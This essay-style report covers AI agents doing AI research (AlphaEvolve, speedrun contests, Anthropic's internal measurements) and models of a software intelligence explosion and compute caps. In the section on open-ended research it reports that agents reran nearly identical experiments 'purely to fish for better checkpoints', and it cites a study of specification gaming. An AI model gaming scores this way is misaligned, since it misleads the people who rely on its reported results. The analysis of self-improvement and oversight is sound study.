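AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025, improves programs by changing them and measuring the results. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then runs by itself:

1. The system picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
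2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model writes a change to the chosen program.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the database.

A fast version of Google's Gemini model writes many of the changes, and a stronger version occasionally contributes better ones. The changes first go through tests that use little compute, and only the promising ones go on to the full evaluation, which can take around 100 hours of computing.

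DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a low-level program for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each large multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes in its search, and the team checked the rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one engineers had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for such work.

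The block size doesn't affect the answer, so nobody had to train a model to check that the new rule was safe. The reordered loops in scikit-learn didn't need that check either, but a programmer could work out on paper how many steps those loops saved. AlphaEvolve had to time its candidates on real chips, which makes its method search rather than armchair insight. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples from the language model are typically enough for a task. If 1,000 candidates each needed the full 100 hours, one search would take 100,000 hours of computing.

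Intelligence still made a difference. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch used millions of samples and gained nothing from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many and does better with stronger models. AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more context, so the improvement can't all be credited to stronger models. In one set of ablations, results got worse when the team used only a small language model, and also when every proposal started from the same original program instead of building on earlier successes. Better reasoning raised *p*, the share of candidates that work, but the system still needed the feedback.

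### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, described a simpler system called autoresearch. An AI agent changes the training code of a small language model, runs it, and keeps the changes that help. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements, one for every 35 experiments. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. If they had all helped equally, each would have contributed about half a percent.

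*An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists some of the changes, including new constants for AdamW, an extra multiplier in the attention calculation, and different random seeds. Changing the seed only changes the random numbers that training starts from, so any improvement from it is luck. Karpathy called the other adjustments real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

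### Eighteen models in the same contest

The public contest that helped establish Muon has a version that counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, worked on this for two weeks, using about 10,000 runs and about 14,000 chip-hours. The Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry, which took 2,990.

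The winning recipe relied heavily on methods that human entrants had published. The Opus agent found one of the most important, a variant of Muon, only because the team restarted it after it had stopped working, and the restart made it look at the public entries again. In a separate phase, the team accepted only new ideas. The agents proposed many but could not make any of them work.

Prime Intellect then ran a larger test with 18 models and no internet access, which comes closest to the comparison the third premise requires. Each agent had eight H200 chips and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps by then. The table gives the best run by each of six models, as reported in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026).

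| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so small differences in the table mean little. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the team compared models after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written. This is good evidence that a more capable researcher gets more from the same experiments. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from intelligence, because newer models have often also been trained on more recent papers.

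The stronger models won by running better experiments, not by having better ideas. Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and all the successful ingredients resembled published methods. The best models repeated borderline results with several random seeds, retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one failed run, or blamed the idea for a bug in their own code. The stronger models' better research taste reduced the number of experiments they needed, but they still had to run experiments.

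The agents' attempts to improve Muon mathematically show why they still needed experiments. Muon is designed to give every direction in an update a strength of 1, but its usual approximation left strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients that brought them to within 0.1% of 1 in precise arithmetic. By the usual argument for Muon, this should have lowered the loss, but the loss rose from 3.287 to 3.289, a difference that might be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol tried two other refinements of the same calculation, and both raised the loss.

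AI contributions to such contests may be getting more original. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found four official speed records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to both an AI agent and a person. It judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar race to train an image classifier, older models mostly shortened the training schedule, while Anthropic's newer Fable introduced ideas of its own.

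### Redesigning a whole training program

Another system of 2026 could change the learning algorithm and the code together, and it made training several times faster. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, write the time to reach a given quality as

training time = number of updates × average time per update

Engineers who optimise code normally reduce only the second factor. Chen and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, gave an agent 20 hours per search to reduce either one. For one language model with 1.7 billion weights, the agent's program completed fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a particular kind of data) in 229 seconds, on data it had not seen during the search. A tuned standard program took 3,224 seconds, 14.1 times as long, and a more specialised program took 3.5 times as long. Across the four main tests, the agent's programs were 3.8 to 14.1 times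 faster than the standard ones.

Most of this gain came from engineering. The agent first packed short examples together, so that the chip wasted less work on padding, and merged operations that the standard program ran separately. These changes alone made training 5.19 times faster on the data used to guide the search. Later changes, including one to the loss that let the model learn in fewer updates, raised the speed-up to 6.97 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first changes account for about 85% of the total. On a cheaper consumer chip, less precise arithmetic contributed much more, and the agent invented a way to sort numbers that let it calculate gradients with only four bits per number.

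The evaluation also shows why reasoning alone was not enough. A new learning rule can reduce the number of updates needed on one dataset and increase it on another, so every change had to pass a timed training run on hidden data. These tests use up some of the time saved. The new program saves about 50 minutes per use, so if the search kept one chip busy for all 20 hours, somebody would have to use the program about 24 times to recover that time. Chen and colleagues tested only small models, and they tested fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

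### Anthropic's account of its own research

AI companies have better evidence than outsiders about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts. In the table, the staff's estimate and the April 2026 scores are for Mythos Preview, then the company's best model.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
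| Code per engineer | 8 times as much as in 2024 | Lines merged per day, second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output | About 4 times as much as without AI | Median of 130 research staff, March 2026 |
| Speeding up a small training program | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | The same test for every new model |
| Progress on one open safety problem | 97% of the possible gain, against 23% for two people | Agents worked 800 hours in total, the people about a week |
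| Choosing the next research step | Better than the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Another Claude model judged 129 cases |

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity and thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program was. But a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster, so the test shows that AI now far exceeds people at this kind of optimisation.

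The safety problem was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Agents designed all the experiments and spent about $18,000 on computing, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Many of the Transformer changes and optimisers that people invented failed for the same reason.

The test of choosing the next step is most relevant to the second premise, that reasoning can tell good ideas from bad. But Anthropic picked cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, which made the human easier to beat. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

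METR (2026) argued in July that reports of AI contributions to research are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report successes. It also cited an earlier survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

A large speed-up in one kind of work can produce a much smaller one overall. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

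overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Anthropic has already met this problem, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic also expects progress to speed up even if AI never develops good research taste, for a reason that contradicts the armchair-insight model. It holds that "eureka!" moments are rare and that large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments people can run and how quickly. Anthropic sells a system that excels at running experiments, so it has an interest in this view. But the history of the Transformer suggests that a rare idea can contribute more than years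 of small improvements, and automating the small improvements would not necessarily bring the next such idea sooner.

### Open-ended research questions

Most of these tests give the AI system a number to improve, but researchers often have to decide what to measure and what result would settle the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tabular data could detect that its inputs had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for chips.

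The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They found the relevant literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were also close to the original authors', so a lack of ideas was not the main problem.

The agents failed mostly at judging their ideas. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents had access to AI reviewers that pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half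 of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. To check whether the result depended on one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which failed in nearly all the same ways. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores.

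Stronger models have since done only somewhat better at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for post-training and gave each 3,000 chip-hours. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

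The training data for the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper. Astra did best of all the models but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. A model that can't reproduce a method's results after seeing the paper lacks something besides the idea, such as the skill to get the details right or the persistence to continue after early failures. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results.

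AI systems do better where the goal is clear. On Jaffe and Sherburn's small tasks, the best system beat the human standard. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that carried out a whole post-training project for about $12,000. Once the agents could handle the practical work, the clearest remaining limit was the lack of variety in their ideas.

### Mathematics, where a proof is enough

The armchair-insight model should work best in mathematics, where a proof establishes a result without any experiment. AI has made quick progress there. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who has counted about fifty problems that AI has helped to solve and about six hundred that remain.

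AlphaEvolve's results show the difference between mathematics and AI research. It worked on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known answer in about 75% of them and beating it in about 20%. One discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. Anyone can confirm by algebra that the method works for every such pair, but no comparable calculation can show that a new optimiser will train a larger model faster.

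The *c*/*p* calculation shows how much fast checking matters. Suppose that only one candidate in a million works. If a computer can check a proof in one second, it will need about 12 days to check a million. If each candidate is a training method that takes 10^21 FLOP to test, the same search would take one H100 about 80,000 years. AI could therefore make rapid progress in mathematics even with poor judgement about which candidates were promising, as long as it could produce enough of them.

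Tao's description of AI as good at exploring a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest" fits this explanation. But quick checking isn't enough by itself, because a computer that proposed proofs at random would almost never find a correct one. The systems must also reason well enough to propose promising candidates. If reasoning ability were the main limit on progress in machine learning too, the same systems should be inventing much better training methods, yet GPT-6 Astra couldn't fully match one it had probably read about. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the same model holds the record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so strength in mathematics doesn't fully carry over even to programming.

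The systems described here made their gains by testing candidates. A defender of the model can reply that machine learning lacks a theory to reason with, and that AI systems this good at mathematics may soon supply one and might derive more rules like µP. This is plausible. The comparison is also recent, and companies may be using unpublished methods derived by AI.

### Has training become more efficient any faster?

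If AI has made research several times faster, the compute needed for a given level of performance should now be falling faster than before. The available estimates are too imprecise to show whether it is. Epoch AI's most recent overall estimate, from February 2026, ranges from twofold to fiftyfold a year. An increase from threefold to ninefold a year would double the pace of progress, since two years' gains would then take one, but both rates lie within that range.

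Other measures have accelerated. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic points out that the length of software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to eightfold. But companies have also spent far more on training compute, so longer tasks don't show that they are using each unit of compute better.

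Falling prices don't show it either. The price of getting a task done depends on what a company charges per token and how many tokens the model needs. It can fall because of cheaper chips, lower profit margins, faster software for running models, or distillation from a larger model. Distillation, for example, doesn't make the next frontier model cheaper to train. Progress can also leave prices unchanged, because a company that learns to train twice as efficiently may spend the savings on a better model and charge the same as before.

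Delays also make the question harder to answer. An idea that an AI system finds today has to pass larger tests before a company uses it in a major training run, and outsiders can estimate the gain only after the model comes out. Even then, companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. The strongest AI systems doing research in late 2026 could therefore be speeding up progress substantially even if published estimates don't show it yet.

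A controlled experiment would be more informative than waiting for better trends. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in November 2025 that experiments were the best way to improve the evidence on this subject. Starting from Prime Intellect's contest, researchers could give models of different ability the same number of training runs, then test each model's best recipe at a hundred times the compute. A lead for the stronger models that grew or held steady at the larger scale would support the third premise. If the lead disappeared, their advantage would have come mostly from fitting the recipe to a small model.

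## What the model implies for self-improving AI and for limits on research

If better training methods come mainly from reasoning, AI systems that reason well could improve AI software without waiting for new chips. Each improvement would supply more or better artificial researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. This feedback loop is called a software intelligence explosion when it makes AI software improve ever faster without more hardware. Such a loop is more likely if the armchair-insight model is correct. The model also matters for attempts to slow AI down, because governments can monitor chips far more easily than ideas.

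### From insight to explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 argument required little more than a machine that is better than people at designing machines. The modern version, stated in full, has five premises.

1. AI systems learn to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, or cleverer ones.
3. More or cleverer researchers make faster progress even if they get no extra compute for experiments.
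4. Improvements don't become harder to find faster than research effort grows.
5. Nothing else, such as the time it takes to train each new model, stops the loop.

The premise about experiments applies the armchair-insight model to the future. If that premise is false, the new researchers will spend most of their time waiting to use chips, even if all the other premises are true.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the fullest case for the loop. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be very inefficient, needing thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's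 thought, but they would become more efficient. As a rough guess, software efficiency would then double every month or two instead of every six months. Whether progress would keep accelerating after that depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

### Returns to research

Let *E* be all the research effort so far and *A* the efficiency of AI software, with both starting at 1. The returns to research, *r*, link the two:

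*A* = *E*^*r*

Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. In the pure-insight case, AI systems do all the research and need no experiments. A fixed stock of chips can run a number of them proportional to *A*, so effort accumulates at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = *A* = *E*^*r*

and the proportional growth rate of efficiency is

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *r* × *E*^(*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this rate rises as effort accumulates, and efficiency in theory becomes infinite after a finite time. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady. If *r* is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

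| *r* | Days taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

If *r* is 3, all further doublings would happen within about 80 days. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but nobody knows how far they lie above the level of the first automated researchers. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress could still be alarmingly fast, with software improving 32-fold in 300 days. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve by roughly that much in a year from software, hardware and spending combined.

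### Why nobody knows the value of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
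| Programs for solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They guessed that *r* for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because some past progress probably depended on growing compute. The lower range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle in AI progress.

The data behind these ranges are poor. The estimate for algorithms in general compares efficiency growth of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimate for image recognition uses the number of researchers in the field and measures how efficiently networks train, but the loop also depends on how efficiently trained systems run, which may improve at a different rate.

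Two corrections to the estimates of *r* for language models have opposite effects. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the usual estimates assume efficiency triples each year, while his best guess is a tenfold gain. Because *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, his figure alone would roughly double it (ln 10 / ln 3 is about 2.1). But the estimates also attribute to researchers gains that appeared only because companies trained larger models. Forethought calculates from the MIT experiments that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That would roughly halve *r*. The two corrections roughly cancel, but both are so uncertain that *r* could easily be above or below 1.

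The formula also treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one, which is especially awkward for a theory about intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output that a chip yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and by Tadepalli's formula even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

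Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability figure relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, so it in effect assumes that the premise about experiments is true.

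### Adding the experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five things that could hold the loop back: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. The dispute over experiment compute bears most directly on the armchair-insight model. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights it is

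*Y* = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is experiment compute, all relative to today. The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable when *ρ* is 1, but when it is below 0, a fixed amount of either one sets a maximum for *Y*, however much the other grows.

Suppose *K* stays at 1 and *ρ* is −0.2. With ten times as much labour, *L*^−0.2 is about 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.82, and raising it to the power −5 gives a pace of 2.8. A thousand times as much labour gives about 10. As labour grows without limit, *L*^−0.2 falls to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^−5. If the formula holds, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could therefore speed up progress only 32-fold. Davidson works through this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent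 a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

The five researchers Forethought interviewed considered a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The middle column of the table shows the formula's results for this 900-fold increase in labour.

| *ρ* | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
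| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | No ceiling |

The researchers' guesses of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up are consistent with any *ρ* from −1 to about −0.07, so they hardly narrow down its value. The comparison is rough because compute also kept growing in their scenario. Economists' estimates of *ρ* for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to sixfold.

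A ceiling on how fast research effort can accumulate would eventually end an explosion, even with a high *r*, because each further doubling of efficiency would take more effort than the last. If *ρ* is 0, there is no ceiling, but an explosion requires a higher *r* than in the pure-insight case. If compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula for comparing companies, *r* must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

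A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raises a serious objection to the formula by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a normal person. Applied there, the same formula would give the absurd result that billions of superintelligences would barely outpace Bob. The formula's ceiling depends on assuming that labour and compute happen to be in balance today. The formula is also symmetrical, so it implies that unlimited compute with today's staff would also speed up progress only 32-fold. Yet the compute available for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet. The exact ceilings therefore mean little, though researchers could still run short of experiments.

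### Two measurements with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond to this change by buying far more compute per employee.

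Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1 and none if it is above 1. Using total research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. When they replaced total compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

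The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A FLOP became cheaper, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. We can't tell from the data which measure is right, and some of the data are guesses. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but both results could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

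If small experiments are informative enough, the premise that researchers can manage without extra compute is plausible. If experiments have to be near the size of the largest models, it probably fails. Whitfill and Wu calculate that an intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this is unlikely, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

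### Why informed people still disagree

Steven Byrnes, who divided algorithmic progress into five categories, makes the most extreme forecast, and it doesn't depend on *r*. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and never from language models. His main evidence is the human cortex, which seems to use much the same learning method throughout and has let people master farming, mathematics and rocketry without a redesign. The genome that specifies the brain is small, so the method can't be very complicated. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research.

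The brain shows that a much better way of learning from limited data exists, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could find one by thinking, because evolution produced the brain's method through an enormous number of trials. The hardware estimate is also doubtful, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of thousands of gaming cards. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers experimenting with toy models, so his forecast allows for experiments but requires that they use little compute.

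Yudkowsky's case rests on how much more capable a superintelligence might be than any human. The best and worst AI researchers have much the same kind of brain, so human failures of foresight are weak evidence about a far more capable mind. People could also have found some results sooner by reasoning, such as the rules of µP and part of the error in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. A superintelligence might find many more in the records of old experiments. These are good reasons not to treat human performance as the limit, but they don't indicate how many fewer experiments a superintelligence would need.

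Davidson and Eth argue that better algorithms ease the shortage of experiments, because when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the explosion again requires only that *r* exceed 1. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. Developers can also improve prompts, or the software that gives a model tools and memory, without large training runs. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson argues that a compute shortage would have to block all of these routes at once to prevent an explosion. He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that the shortage matters little until AI labour has grown perhaps 100,000-fold.

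They treat training time in a similar way. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company can make its next training run a third as long and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. Successive runs could keep getting shorter, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

Much of this depends on whether efficiency gains apply to small experiments. The Transformer's advantage was far smaller in small runs than at the frontier, and gains of that kind don't greatly reduce the compute that small experiments need. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, bases his case for strong compute limits mainly on this pattern. He argues that researchers on fixed hardware would lose the gains that came from training a few good designs at ever larger scale, and would have to replace them with improvements that work at the same scale. He doubts that large improvements of that sort are easy to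 find, since nobody has found them. Ho thinks better data might offer a way around the limit, because AI systems improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

Davidson and Ho differ more in their arguments than in their forecasts. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of nearly the same event. Neither estimate comes from a tested model.

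### Would a far better mind need fewer experiments?

Perfect judgement about which ideas work would save a lot of compute, but only up to a limit. If one idea in fifty works, a mind that tested only the ideas that work would get 50 times as many successes from the same compute. To do better, it would have to use less compute per test, find ideas with larger gains, or be sure enough of an idea to skip the test. Only skipping the test is armchair insight in the strict sense.

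Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much improved judgement could achieve. One believed that many people already choose experiments well, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get, and that old experiments offer little guidance for new research. Another believed that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection could help a great deal.

Quintin Pope, the alignment researcher who corrected Yudkowsky about GANs, objected more generally on the podcast AXRP that becoming competent in a new domain requires data from that domain. Learning to edit genes did not teach scientists to build machines out of individual molecules, and Pope thinks no amount of rationality would let someone build them without experiments. In his view, AI overtook people fastest at chess and Go because the rules determine who has won. It did well at predicting how proteins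 fold because biologists had already collected many examples.

The host, Daniel Filan, replied that some people learn more than others from the same data, and that science has developed habits of thought that work in many fields. Pope agreed and said he expects AI systems to become better than people at learning from data. How much new data each advance requires remains in dispute.

In AI research, the new data come from training runs, so Pope's objection is another version of the compute limit. It matters more the more a new method differs from old ones. Models trained on past results were fairly good at choosing between two familiar kinds of method, but forecasts of much larger training runs based on smaller ones varied widely. Past results will probably be least useful for new methods at a scale nobody has tried.

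Outside AI research, data have to come from the real world. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that robotics and fusion power need physical tests, which would be extremely slow compared with the amount of thinking AI could do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could slow self-improvement, and that this might be good. AI systems could therefore become superhuman at improving their training scores long before they do at medicine or engineering.

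### What limits on chips would achieve

If insight alone is enough to improve algorithms, limits on compute become less effective as methods improve. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After five years, the largest legal run would match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. Governments that wanted to slow AI would then need secrecy, limits on hiring and restrictions on research. If experiments are the main constraint, a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods, and the treaty stays effective for longer. The historical evidence partly supports each view, since GPT-2's training budget would have covered most of the older innovations in Peter Barnett's catalogue but none of those from 2024.

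Secrecy matters for both armchair insights and the results of expensive experiments, but for different reasons. Anyone who knows an armchair insight can explain it in a few sentences, but an equally able rival may think of it independently, as happened with the VAE. An experimental result is just as easy to explain but much harder to rediscover. A researcher who changes companies knowing which fifty ideas failed could save the new employer a lot of compute.

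AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. In the pure-insight case, halving the number of chips halves the number of AI researchers, so every doubling of efficiency takes twice as long, and an explosion that would have taken 80 days takes 160. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore delay the explosion even if experiments were unnecessary. A limit on the size of training runs would do so only if it also covered the chips that run AI researchers.

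Regulators would have the most difficulty if Byrnes's forecast were correct. If a gaming card were enough to train a superintelligence, tens of thousands of groups could do it once the method was known, and inspecting data centres would achieve little. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that he considers the idea a waste of time.

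### Proposals to restrict research

Some proposals already include limits on research. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and ban research on better AI algorithms. The paper describes banning research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that a ban is necessary because the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

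Forethought argues that scale-dependent innovations weaken this reasoning. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, efficiency would improve more slowly under a cap, so the cap would last longer and researchers would need less monitoring. The opposite policy looks worse, as in the *AI 2040* plan, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. More compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise and brings new ones within reach, so the plan would have to suppress discoveries that were becoming more obvious every year.

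This argument favours caps on compute, but it has two weak points. Nobody has shown that the gains from better data or reasoning training depend on scale in the same way as the gains from the Transformer. And a company could distil a model trained before the cap into smaller legal ones, which a cap that counted only the smaller models' compute would not prevent.

A research ban is also hardest to enforce if progress comes from armchair insight, which is when a ban would be most necessary. Inspectors can look for a large cluster running experiments, but they have little to look for if someone can make the same discovery with a notebook or by questioning an AI system.

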